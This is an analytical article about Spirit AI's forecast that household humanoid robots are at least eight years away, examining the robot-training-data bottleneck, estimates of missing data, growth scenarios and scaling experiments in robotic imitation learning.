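# Spirit AI's data bottleneck argument and its eight-year estimate for humanoid robots in homes

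## What Spirit AI forecast and what its terms mean

Spirit AI is a Chinese company that builds humanoid robots and the software that controls them. Its field is called embodied AI, which means artificial intelligence that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a robot's body. Han Fengtao and Gao Yang started the company around the start of 2024. Han, the chief executive, had been chief technology officer at the industrial-robot maker Rokae. Gao, the chief scientist, earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The company's robot, the Moz1, has a human-like upper body and two arms but moves on wheels.

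Reuters (2026) interviewed Gao at the company's Beijing offices on 17 September 2026 and published *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027* the next day. It reported that robot "brains" could achieve a breakthrough as soon as mid-2027, but that their deployment in homes could take at least eight years because model development faces a data bottleneck. A robot "brain" here is a robot model, the trained software that turns what a robot senses and what people tell it into movements.

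Spirit AI is large for its field, with about 300 employees, more than $670 million raised and a valuation of 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). Its backers include the retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL, which both also use its robots, according to KrASIA's *Entrepreneurship is like playing a game, says Spirit AI co-founder Gao Yang*. Predicting a long wait for its largest possible market doesn't flatter the company, but it does little harm either, because Spirit AI currently sells to factories.

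### The four dates

Gao gave Reuters a staged forecast. Counted from September 2026, it comes out as follows.

| Stage | Forecast | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | An "initial window" over the next one to two years | Up to September 2027 or 2028 |
| GPT-3 milestone (a robot makes a reasonable attempt at whatever people tell it to do) | By mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Shops and other commercial services, simpler tasks only | Two years from now | About September 2028 |
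| Homes | At least eight years | September 2034 or later |

Factories can use the robots before the milestone. Tens of Moz1 robots already work on production lines at CATL and JD.com, and a factory robot can presumably justify its cost by doing one or two fixed jobs, without taking orders for anything else. In the forecast, commercial services follow about a year after the milestone. Homes, which Gao called "far harder than both", follow six years after that.

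The home forecast is also imprecise. "At least" eight years sets a minimum but no maximum, and nobody defined deployment in homes. It could mean the first few paying households or a robot about as common as the dishwasher, and the two could easily be a decade apart.

An undated company profile on the directory site aifun.cc puts Spirit AI's "GPT-3 level" between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027, so Gao's mid-2027 date may be the late end of an older range. No other source confirms the range, so it deserves little weight.

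### Two versions of one interview

Reuters published two accounts of the conversation on 18 September. The first appeared at 09:36 UTC and gave the eight-year figure in its opening sentence. That afternoon, Vlahović (2026) retold it in *“Mozak” robota mogao bi 2027. doživjeti proboj* for the Croatian daily *Glas Slavonije*. He kept the figure and stated explicitly that robots are at least eight years away from homes because a lack of suitable data slows the development of models.

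The longer account followed less than four hours later, at 13:14 UTC by the time stamp on BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). It replaced the eight-year figure with the statement that becoming useful around the house will take "much longer". AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) has the same text. The longer text probably replaced the first on Reuters' own site, though the evidence is indirect. International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026) has a quotation that occurs only in the longer text, with a link to a Reuters address whose wording matches the first headline. The reason for removing the figure is unknown. An editor may have wanted a plainer opening, or someone may have doubted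 the number.

Neither version quotes Gao directly on the home forecast or gives a calculation for it, and no fuller account in Chinese has come to light. The eight-year figure therefore rests on one paraphrase of an expert's judgement, which Reuters removed within the day. The figure may still be right, but nobody outside the company can check how Gao reached it, or whether he used any method more formal than a guess.

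The two accounts also leave unclear whether the robots would complete tasks or only attempt them, and this second problem matters more for the gap between the dates. The longer version opens with a forecast that humanoid robots could "complete most general-purpose tasks" from spoken orders alone, perhaps as early as 2027. Gao, quoted a few paragraphs later, says only that a person will be able to speak to a robot and it will "execute a series of reasonable physical actions to attempt the task". International Business Times also used "complete".

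If robots could complete most tasks in 2027, a further seven years before they entered homes would be very hard to explain, because nearly everything people want from a household robot would already work. Only price, safety and perhaps taste would remain as obstacles. A long wait is much less surprising if robots can only make a sensible attempt at most tasks in 2027, so some of the apparent gap between the two dates comes from a journalist's choice of verb.

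### What the milestone promises

The name of the milestone comes from language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It could respond plausibly to almost any written prompt, but its responses were often wrong. ChatGPT, which brought the technology to a mass audience in 2022, ran on an improved successor, GPT-3.5.

Gao uses the same two names for stages in robotics. He described the later one, the GPT-3.5 stage, in an August 2025 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which KrASIA published in translation. A robot at that stage would take requests for "almost anything" and complete 70–80% of them, including errands such as fetching a bottle of water from outside the house. The interviewer recalled that Gao had predicted that robots would reach this stage in four years, which would put it at about 2029.

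The headline on the longer Reuters story, which refers to a "ChatGPT-style breakthrough" next year, overstates Gao's forecast. On his scale, ChatGPT corresponds to the GPT-3.5 stage, and he forecast the stage before that for mid-2027.

Even at the later stage, a household robot given ten instructions a day would fail at two or three of them. Han has argued that such robots' mistakes do little harm. In a 2025 interview with 36Kr, published in English as KrASIA's *This startup thinks large models will finally make robots useful*, he contrasted a robot that grabs the wrong tissue, and can try again, with a self-driving car that crashes. His argument is fair for tissues but less reassuring for a pan of hot oil, which a robot that does "almost anything" will eventually have to handle.

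Gao's statements form a fairly coherent sequence, with reasonable attempts in 2027, success most of the time around 2029, and robots in homes no earlier than 2034. But he made them a year apart, and technical progress or a change of mind may since have shifted the 2029 date.

Gao attached no success rate to the 2027 milestone, which weakens it as a forecast. A robot that walks to the fridge, opens it and then knocks over the milk has arguably still performed the reasonable series of actions the milestone requires. Spirit AI's existing 90% success rate doesn't resolve this, because it covers only simple tasks in structured living-room environments, while the milestone concerns the range of tasks a robot will take on.

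Gao told Reuters that when the company began, a robot could do only one isolated task well, such as pouring water or folding a piece of clothing. He said today's robots carry out continuous, complex workflows over large areas, but they still have trouble with unfamiliar tasks and with fine movements, such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

The technical name for that last difficulty is generalisation, which means success with rooms, objects or tasks that were absent from the training data. In the 2025 interview, Gao gave the example of a robot that has trained only on iPhones and then encounters a foldable phone. If the robot can still make out the phone's shape, work out how the phone will behave and handle it correctly, it has generalised.

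### How a robot model gets its abilities

Most companies in the field, including Spirit AI, now build vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movement. Older systems split the job among separate programs for perception, planning and control. In a January 2026 press release, *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source*, Spirit AI argued that a single model loses less information along the way and behaves more consistently over tasks with many stages.

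Gao gives "Put the phone in the drawer" as an example of a command the model has to handle. The robot must pick up the phone, open the drawer, place the phone inside and close the drawer, though the command mentions only one of those actions. Gao said in 2025 that most VLAs could not break the command down this way. The model also has to be small enough to run on the computer inside a robot. Han gave the size of the language part as three to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and that of the whole model as under ten billion.

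By Han's account to KrASIA, Spirit AI trains its models in three steps, which follow the training of language models closely:

1. Pretraining is the first, broad step. The model processes enormous amounts of internet video, from YouTube, the Chinese service iQiyi and elsewhere. The videos show a great variety of places and objects, but they are imprecise. A cooking video shows a hand turning a tap and contains no record of the forces involved, or of the commands that would make a robot's arm do the same.
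2. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more exact set of recordings. The company gets these by teleoperation: a person steers a robot remotely through a task while the equipment records it. Each such recording is a demonstration, and the model learns to imitate it. Demonstrations are precise and there are never many of them, since every hour of recording takes up an hour of somebody's working day.
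3. Reinforcement learning comes last. The robot practises a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Han said the purpose is to raise the success rate.

Han compared the first two steps to learning to swim. Videos teach the basics, and then a coach takes over in the water.

By 2026 Spirit AI also relied heavily on recordings of people's own movements as training material. About 1,000 contractors across China wear data-collection equipment in households and on production lines. Recordings of people or robots handling objects are called interaction data, and companies usually count them in hours. At the Beijing offices, a Reuters reporter watched dozens of young people wearing sensors repeatedly open fridges, unlock safes and cut vegetables. In company material in TechNode Global's *Spirit AI Lands $280M to Scale Embodied AI Through “Dirty Data”*, Spirit AI claims that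 its wearable devices cut the cost of data by 90% compared with teleoperation.

Spirit AI calls varied, unscripted recordings "dirty data". It gives its operators a goal and lets them decide how to reach it, so the recordings differ from one another and include detours. At other training centres in China, an operator may have to repeat a movement more than 50 times to get one clean example. Gao told Reuters that models improved faster with dirty data.

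The company's public evidence for that is suggestive at best. In January 2026 it announced that Spirit v1.5, which it had trained largely on such data, ranked first on RoboChallenge, a benchmark that uses real robots, ahead of a leading American model (Xinhua Silk Road, *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark*, 2026). But the ranking compares whole models, which differ in design as well as data, so it can't show how much the dirty data contributed.

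### The argument for eight years, step by step

Neither founder has set out the reasoning behind the home forecast as an argument. The reconstruction below is based on the Reuters interview and their earlier statements.

1. The model is the weakest part of the robot.
2. What a model can do depends mainly on the amount and quality of its training data.
3. Suitable data is scarce.
4. Homes vary more than factories do, so a robot needs more data, and more varied data, to work in them.
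5. Therefore homes come last, after factories and commercial services.

Gao stated the first premise when he told Reuters that the brain is "the weakest link in the complete robotics stack". Han agreed in 2025 that the abilities of the model would hold back embodied AI in general, but for humanoid robots in particular he also listed dexterous hands, battery life, force sensors, electronic skin and walking on two legs, which the Moz1 avoids by using wheels. He said these were problems of materials and engineering that AI alone could not solve. For example, a robot may fail to unscrew a bottle cap because its model has seen too few of them, or because its fingers can't feel the thread slip. In the second case, more hours of video would not help much.

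Han supported the second premise with a scaling law, a regular, measured relation between the amount of training data and performance. He told KrASIA that embodied AI follows one, as language models do, and that its abilities would keep rising as the quality and amount of data increased. He gave no measurements for this in the interview.

Other companies share the complaint in the third premise. Nine days before the Reuters story, Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) reported that robot makers found the data on sale in China to be growing fast but uneven in quality, and said purpose-built collection centres lack the complexity of real factories. The shortage is of *suitable* data, so a company can have a lot of data and still not have enough that it can use. Spirit AI itself claims more than 200,000 hours of interaction data. Gao thinks simulation,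 which many competitors use to save money, can only partly make up the shortage. Simulators handle rigid objects well, but flexible ones such as electric cables remain a problem.

In 2025, however, Han called the shortage of talent the biggest bottleneck, and he credited Gao with the view that it would remain so for three years. Gao told KrASIA that August that large-scale data collection made little sense yet, because robot hardware was changing so quickly that old recordings would lose their value. More than 95% of the company's training data came from the internet at the time, but a year later the company had 1,000 people collecting data.

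This change of position is smaller than it looks, because Gao objected mostly to recordings tied to one machine, and a recording of a person's hands stays usable when the robot's arm changes. Still, within about a year the founders changed their diagnosis of what holds the field back, which is a reason for caution about any diagnosis that has to hold until 2034.

The fourth premise, the least controversial in the argument, comes from Han. He said that every home is different and consumer settings are unpredictable, while factories are relatively structured. He singled out battery plants as promising early customers because they employ many people on fairly simple work.

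If the premises hold, they support the prediction that robots will reach factories first and homes last, but they don't support a specific date. To get a date, Gao would need to estimate how much data a household robot requires, how much of it exists, and how fast the supply is growing. He would also need to explain why the shortage delays some goals much more than others. The same shortage affects the mid-2027 milestone, which he expects to reach in less than a year, so a reasonable attempt at a task must need far less data than dependable work in a stranger's kitchen. Gao gives no data quantities in the interview, so readers can't tell how much less.

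## Calculations of how much robot data is missing

Several people outside Spirit AI have tried to estimate how much robot data is missing. Nearly all of them start by comparing robots with language models, whose training material mostly existed before anyone thought of training them.

### Why text was ready and movement wasn't

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the internet. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) gives that figure and a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. There is no comparable public stock of robot data.

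Text also contains the correct answers needed to train a model. A developer can make many exercises from one passage by showing the model the first part, having it predict what comes next, and checking the prediction against the rest.

A robot model learns from the same kind of exercise, but somebody has to produce the answers. During a teleoperated demonstration, equipment records the camera images and the robot's state at each moment. In training, the model receives the data from one moment and predicts the next movement, for example as a set of joint angles. The training process then corrects the model according to how far its prediction was from what the operator did.

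When a person opens a jar, nothing records the angle of the wrist or the pressure of the fingers, and before robots, nobody had a reason to record such measurements. Teleoperation supplies some of this data, but Potter points out that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so their recordings of delicate work may not be very good.

### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known estimate comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model, the usual starting point for a VLA. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings, by comparison,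 came to about one year. Goldberg credits the conversion into time to Kevin Black of the American robot-model company Physical Intelligence.

The editorial omits the intermediate steps, but a rough check is easy. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a token is three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute without stopping, reading the training text would take about 780 million hours, or 89,000 years. This estimate excludes images.

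A "year" here means 8,760 hours of continuous material, so 100,000 years is 876 million hours. The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives about 10,000 hours for the recordings used to train Physical Intelligence's first model. That is slightly more than one year, and it may well be the dataset Goldberg meant.

These are years of data, not calendar years. Goldberg wrote that at current rates a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years, but this assumes the world keeps collecting only one year of data per year. He noted that many people and robots working in parallel had recorded the one-year set in less than a year. The useful part of his estimate is the ratio of data needed to data collected, which is 100,000 to one.

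The ratio also depends on the language model chosen. At the same reading speed, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take about 16 million hours, or 1,800 years, roughly a fiftieth of Goldberg's total. The name of Gao's mid-2027 milestone, taken literally, would refer to this smaller amount. That would fit a forecast in which the milestone comes early and robots reach homes late, though there is no sign that Gao reasoned this way.

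Other estimates of the amount needed are lower. 董 reported in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* that Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker Agibot, called for about 100 million hours of data at a forum in July 2026. He expected that amount to let robots understand open-ended instructions and complete 70–80% of common tasks out of the box. Gao gave the same success rate for his later GPT-3.5 stage. Yao also runs Mifeng, a company that produces robot training data, so he has a financial interest in a high estimate.

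Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026) describes an August panel at which the technology chief of another data company thought that VLAs for handling objects might need at least 100,000 to one million hours of data. Goldberg's total is almost 9,000 times the lowest of these estimates. Peng Pai, whose company makes street-cleaning robots, told the same panel that many such figures are converted from language-model token counts and that nobody can yet verify or refute them.

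### Stocks and targets in 2026

Spirit AI had more than 200,000 hours of interaction data in February 2026 and planned to pass one million by the end of the year, according to its release in TechNode Global. That meant adding about 800,000 hours in ten months, mostly through its roughly 1,000 contractors.

The 90% saving that the company claims over teleoperation is plausible for the recording itself, since nobody has to buy or steer a robot. But EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. If Spirit AI's costs are similar, most of its spending on data goes to preparation, which cheaper recording doesn't reduce.

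Its competitors have equally large plans. In March, the chairman of ACE Robotics, a company affiliated with the Chinese AI firm SenseTime, said the industry was still at the level of 100,000 hours of data. ACE planned to reach 10 million hours by 2027 (CnTechPost, *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away*, 2026). The start-up Riemann Dynamics had trained a model on 232,000 hours by August and wanted a million by the end of the year. It thought it might be the first company in the world to reach that total (ITBear, *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了*, 2026).

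Mifeng had already announced on 31 August that it had passed one million hours of data, all recorded without robots, in more than 10,000 real environments (Yicai's *觅蜂已累计生产超过100万小时高质量无本体数据* (2026)). The American company Generalist had passed 500,000 hours in April, according to GeekPark's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. In November the chipmaker NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of human demonstrations from an internal collection of one million, according to O’Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026).

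ITBear also quotes a consultancy's estimate that the world had only about 500,000 hours of high-quality interaction data. Either that estimate was out of date when it appeared, or the consultancy defines high quality much more strictly than the companies do.

Most of these very large collections are recordings of people, which belong at the bottom of what researchers call the data pyramid. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a version with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle, and recordings from real robots at the top.

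Spirit AI's pyramid is slightly different. Its head of pretraining, Guo Junliang, told the Huxiu panel that the middle layer consists of demonstrations by people holding a gripper like a robot's, which brings the recording closer to what the robot will see and do.

The top layer is much thinner. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) reported that a humanoid-robot centre in Beijing, with more than 150 robots on nearly 6,000 square metres, had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data by September. Goldberg's 876 million hours is about 29,000 times that amount, but under 900 times the total if a million hours of human recordings are included. Experiments are needed to determine whether those recordings should count, but including them makes the gap more than thirty times smaller.

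### How the date depends on growth

The following calculation is an illustration, not Spirit AI's method. If 1,000 people each recorded five usable hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 1.25 million hours annually, which puts the company's 2026 target within reach of its workforce. Five hours is a generous assumption. A manager at the simulation and data company Lightwheel told the Huxiu panel that a skilled recorder works eight to ten hours a day and that only a third to a half of the footage is usable, which gives about 2.7 to 5 usable hours.

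Reaching 876 million hours would take 700 years at a steady 1.25 million hours a year, or eight years with a steady workforce of 87,500 people. At 600 to 800 yuan an hour for capture and preparation, the recordings would cost roughly $75–100 billion. Spirit AI has raised about $670 million since its founding. Prices would presumably fall at that volume, but they would have to fall by more than 99% for that sum to cover the recordings.

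Collections have not been growing at a steady rate, however. If a stock of *S* hours multiplies by *g* every year, it reaches a target of *T* hours after

*t* = ln(*T*/*S*) / ln(*g*)

years. The table starts from one million hours and shows the wait for three targets: GPT-3's text converted to reading time, Yao's estimate and Goldberg's.

| Yearly growth of the stock | 16 million hours | 100 million hours | 876 million hours |
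|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.8 years | 11.4 years | 16.7 years |
| 2 times | 4.0 years | 6.6 years | 9.8 years |
| 2.33 times | 3.3 years | 5.4 years | 8.0 years |
| 4 times | 2.0 years | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |

Goldberg's gap closes in eight years if the stock of robot data multiplies by about 2.3 each year. Closing it takes nearly ten years if the stock doubles annually and about three if it grows tenfold annually. The dates in the table's last column, counted from the end of 2026, range from late 2029 to 2043 only because the assumed growth rate differs.

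Recent growth has been faster than 2.3 times a year. Spirit AI planned a fivefold increase in ten months. Potter cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training sets of language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, robot data would close Goldberg's gap in under five years. Maxinsights, a company that pays people to film their housework, went from $1 million to $250 million in annualised revenue within a year, according to TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights*.

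But fast growth is easy from a tiny base, and it can't last long when each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time. At tenfold growth a year, the third year alone would need more than 600,000 full-time recorders. Over a longer period, growth of two to four times a year seems more likely. If hours are the right thing to count, that puts Gao's eight years towards the slow end of the plausible range.

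Robot data may lack variety more than hours. Several collections reached a million hours during the year, but in late November Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026) still described a bottleneck, because the training data of many VLAs covered too few kinds of setting. Han made a similar point in July in Securities Times' *千寻智能韩峰涛：完美数据教不出能干活的人形机器人* (2026). He said that recording is expensive and quality uneven, but that the most serious problem is a lack of variety, including a lack of failures such as a bottle slipping out of the hand.

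### What an hour is worth

Reading time is an odd unit for robot data because video usually repeats itself more than text does. A camera that films a kitchen counter for an hour takes thousands of nearly identical pictures. At the Huxiu panel, Peng gave the example of a street-cleaning robot, which may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of empty road but a good deal from a single plastic bag at a busy market junction. By this reasoning, robots need even more hours of data than Goldberg's comparison suggests. But a household robot has no use for most of the text a language model is trained on, such as case law and film reviews, so it may need far fewer hours, and nobody knows which of these two errors is larger.

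*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* tries to allow for the repetition. Its target is two trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. It counts one useful token per camera frame at ten frames a second, which gives about 6,300 years of non-stop recording, and then raises this to 70,000 robot-years because no robot collects useful data all day. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. If every robot-year also came with ten years of simulation and ten of human video, the fleet would need 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

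So the same analogy with language models can give an estimate of 100,000 years or about eight months. The second figure is optimistic mostly because the last two divisions treat simulation and human video as full replacements for robot recordings and assume that their benefits multiply. The post concedes that this may be false.

A further objection is that Goldberg's ratio overstates what a robot still has to learn. A VLA usually begins as a vision-language model, which has already learned from text and pictures what a fridge is and that milk belongs in it. Goldberg's 100,000 years of reading and viewing include that knowledge. It helps less with movement. As Guo pointed out to the panel, a language model can do well with an answer that merely sounds reasonable, but a robot arm that is off by a few millimetres may fail completely.

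### Touch

The missing data may also include touch data, which hardly anyone collects. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, argued in 2025 that skilled handling depends on touch and that robots won't learn it from video. If he is right, a million more hours of video would do little to help Gao's robots unscrew the bottle cap they struggle with.

The figures on touch data support his concern. Guo cited FTP-1, a collection of about 3,000 hours of touch recordings from several kinds of sensor and robot. That is well under one percent of the size of the largest sets of human recordings. He thought models could already use touch and that the sensors were the larger obstacle. The Lightwheel manager explained that sensors drift with long use and that a hand in a sensing glove doesn't feel what a bare hand feels, let alone what a robot's gripper would register.

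Some robots can get by without touch data. Peng's street-cleaning robots have to press a brush against the kerb hard enough to lift leaves but not so hard that it breaks, and they judge the pressure by looking at how far the brush has bent. But a wine glass tolerates less error than a brush. If homes need touch data in bulk, someone has to build better sensors first, and the growth rates in the table are for the wrong kind of data.

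### Agibot's critique

Cheng, in *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, interviews Luo Jianlan, Agibot's chief scientist, who rejects the comparison with language models altogether. In language models, a falling error on the training task reliably goes with greater ability. Luo argues that this doesn't automatically hold for robots, because a model can get better at fitting its recordings and still fail when an object slips or a shelf stands somewhere new. (There is some evidence against him, as experiments have found robots completing more of their tasks as the hours of human video increase; *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reviews one.)

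Luo also objects to counting data points, because the field has no agreed unit. Companies that announce millions of them may mean videos, single movements, simulated runs or repetitions of the same task. He would measure progress by how much new data a robot needs to adapt to a new place. In his view, the method works if the first 20 convenience stores each require a lot of new data and the hundredth requires almost none. He said nobody can yet calculate how much data it will take to reach that point, which conflicts with his colleague Yao's figure of 100 million hours.

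The amount could be surprisingly small. Luo suggested in Cheng's interview that data from 10,000 households, together with other methods, might be enough for a robot to cope with all other households, though he added that no one can prove it. Mifeng already records in that many environments, but only some of them are homes. If Luo's guess is right, the data for household robots could exist well before 2034.

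### Goldberg's remedy

Goldberg thinks companies should use conventional engineering to make robots useful now and let the robots collect data while they work, rather than record people for 876 million hours. This "good old-fashioned engineering," as he calls it, uses separate modules for jobs such as planning a movement or filtering a signal. Each module is based on geometry and physics, and engineers can test and replace it separately. Learned models do the parts that engineers can't write down.

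Goldberg's examples are Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's parcel sorters. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and people help out, but customers still find them worth having. In four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. Goldberg expects the data to make the robots better at their current job and then help them with a related one, as Ambi has moved from sorting packages to stacking them. In a later interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he predicted steady progress from one application to the next, without the sudden leap that Gao's milestone implies.

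As a co-founder of Ambi, he has a commercial interest in this view, but the data is real. Twenty-two years is about 193,000 hours, nearly as much as Spirit AI had in February, and it comes from actual robots. However, all of it involves parcels, and no one would expect it to teach a robot to load a dishwasher. The number of hours is therefore a poor guide to what a robot can learn from the data.

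Spirit AI plans to follow a similar path. Han told Securities Times that skills from the Moz1's factory work would gradually move to the Moz2, a new model for shops, hotels and offices, and that homes would come last. That step is difficult because a robot that isn't yet good enough for a kitchen can't collect data by working in one, whereas Waymo could collect data from cars on ordinary roads from the beginning. Until households are willing to let the robots in, companies will have to keep paying people to record their own housework.

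## Experiments on more data and more varied data

Han told KrASIA that embodied AI follows a scaling law but gave no measurements. Gao's research group at Tsinghua had already published some. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how much data a robot needs to do one task with objects and in rooms it has never seen. The paper came out in Spirit AI's first year, and the company's preference for varied recordings probably began with it.

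### Thirty-two places

The group studied two tasks closely. In one, a robot arm picks up a drink bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. The cap stayed on during the tests. In the other, the arm picks up a computer mouse and sets it on a mouse pad, facing forwards. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, so they could work in ordinary rooms without a robot.

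For each task, the researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 real environments, each with its own light, background and clutter, using a different object in each one. They trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 of these environment–object pairs and tested them in eight new environments. The testers shuffled the models and scored each step of a task from 0 to 3 without knowing which model controlled the arm. Other rounds varied only the objects or only the environments. The project used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot runs.

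The results roughly followed a power law:

*Y* = *βX*^*α*

*X* is the number of pairs, and *Y* is the gap between the model's score and a perfect score of 1. The constant *β* is the gap the fitted line gives for a single pair. The exponent *α* is negative and sets how quickly the gap shrinks as *X* grows.

These are the results for the mouse task:

| Environment–object pairs | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
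| 1 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these numbers gives *β* ≈ 1.26 and *α* ≈ −0.68, so each doubling of the pairs cuts the remaining gap by about 38%. A score of 0.99 leaves a gap of 0.01, which requires (1.26 / 0.01)^(1 / 0.68), or roughly 1,200 pairs. Lin and colleagues predicted 1,191 but did not test the prediction.

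With only six data points, this estimate could be wrong in either direction. The last doubling in the table removed 62% of the gap, and at that pace about 140 pairs would be enough. But some errors may persist however many places the data covers, and the curve would then flatten before reaching 0.99.

Repeating demonstrations in the same places helped much less. For the pouring task, the group varied the total number of demonstrations across 16 environments with four objects in each. The score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.76 with 200, then hardly changed, and was 0.73 with all 6,400. The group therefore recommends collecting about 50 demonstrations for each pair of environment and object, in as many different places as possible.

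Four people used this method for two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, and recorded all the data in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the robot succeeded in 85–92.5% of attempts in unfamiliar places.

### From a tabletop to a household

Those success rates are little guide to how a robot would perform across a whole household. Each model could do only one task, and the group left out generalisation to new tasks because they believed it would need data from thousands of tasks. They also avoided drawers, since a large object moving in front of the camera confuses the software that tracks the hand-held gripper. Gao's group therefore did not test his own example of a household command, "Put the phone in the drawer".

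The averages also hide poor results in individual rooms. The robot poured successfully in 85% of attempts overall, but in only two out of five in one of the eight environments. A high average wouldn't help a family whose kitchen was like that one, because the robot would fail there more often than it succeeded.

### Dirty data against scripted data

In its paper, Gao's group recommended varied places and objects, but also advised the people recording to standardise their movements and how long they took. Spirit AI has since dropped the advice to standardise. "Dirty data is the key to scaling VLA models," Gao said in TechNode Global.

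Spirit AI's public evidence for using unscripted data is a comparison in its January 2026 release, *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source*. The company pretrained one model on scripted demonstrations and another on the same amount of unscripted data. The second model learned new tasks faster during fine-tuning. It also had a lower validation error, which measures how far a model's predicted movements are from those in recordings it hasn't trained on. The release doesn't give the hours of data, the size of either difference or any success rates on a robot.

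Without success rates, Spirit AI's result is consistent with better robot performance but doesn't demonstrate it, because Gao's own group had found validation error unreliable. In one of their pouring experiments, a fine-tuning method that needed less compute gave a lower error than the full method (0.0049 against 0.0060), but the robot scored lower with it (0.72 against 0.90).

Dirty data could still have a cost advantage, even if models trained on clean and dirty data performed equally well. If one clean recording takes more than 50 repetitions, as it can at other Chinese centres, a company that keeps nearly everything it records would need far less work to build a data set of the same size.

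### Variety that helps and variety that hurts

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested some kinds of data variety separately in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* Their team included Agibot's Yao Maoqing, who later called for 100 million hours of data. They used a collection of more than a million demonstrations that Agibot had recorded on a single type of robot.

The team first compared three ways of choosing a tenth of the collection for pretraining: recordings from only a tenth of the places, only the tasks most similar to those in the test, and a random tenth of everything. After fine-tuning on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich, the models scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 respectively. The random subset did best even though fewer of its recordings contained the skills the test required (59%, against 71% for the hand-picked tasks).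 When the team changed the surroundings or the objects, pretraining on few places hurt performance more than pretraining on few tasks.

Training on a variety of robots was not essential. A model trained only on Agibot's robot adapted to three other robots about as well as a model trained on many kinds, and it did better when there was plenty of fine-tuning data.

Variety among operators was partly harmful. A robot model predicts a short stretch of movement at a time. If two people move a hand along the same path at different speeds, the model is trained on two different correct answers for the same camera image. Shi and colleagues wrote software that evens out the speeds but keeps the different paths, since those are alternatives worth learning. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain they got from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

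Dirty data contains both kinds of variety. Unscripted operators encounter more situations and use more methods, which should help. They also work at their own pace, which probably doesn't help. Spirit AI could plausibly be right about dirty data and still gain from cleaning it.

The team also measured the effect of adding demonstrations while keeping the range of tasks and places the same. The score was 0.28 without pretraining, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. Their fitted exponent is −0.08, so doubling the number of demonstrations removes about 5% of the gap, compared with 38% per doubling of places in the mouse task. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the contrast is large and fits the Tsinghua group's finding about repetition.

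If the trend in the measured points continued, a score of 0.9 would take more than a trillion demonstrations. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that a million of Agibot's demonstrations total nearly 3,000 hours, so a trillion would be about three billion hours, over three times Goldberg's total. This extrapolation goes a million times past the last data point, which is too far to plan by, but it suggests that recording more of the same kind of data has no realistic chance of closing the gap.

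### Larger collections

More recent experiments use far more data and mostly find that performance keeps rising. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained their model, LingBot-VLA, on teleoperated recordings from nine types of robot, varying the amount from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Success on 25 real tasks rose throughout that range, with no sign of levelling off. A successor model, described in *From Foundation to Application* (2026), uses 50,000 hours of robot data and 10,000 hours of human video.

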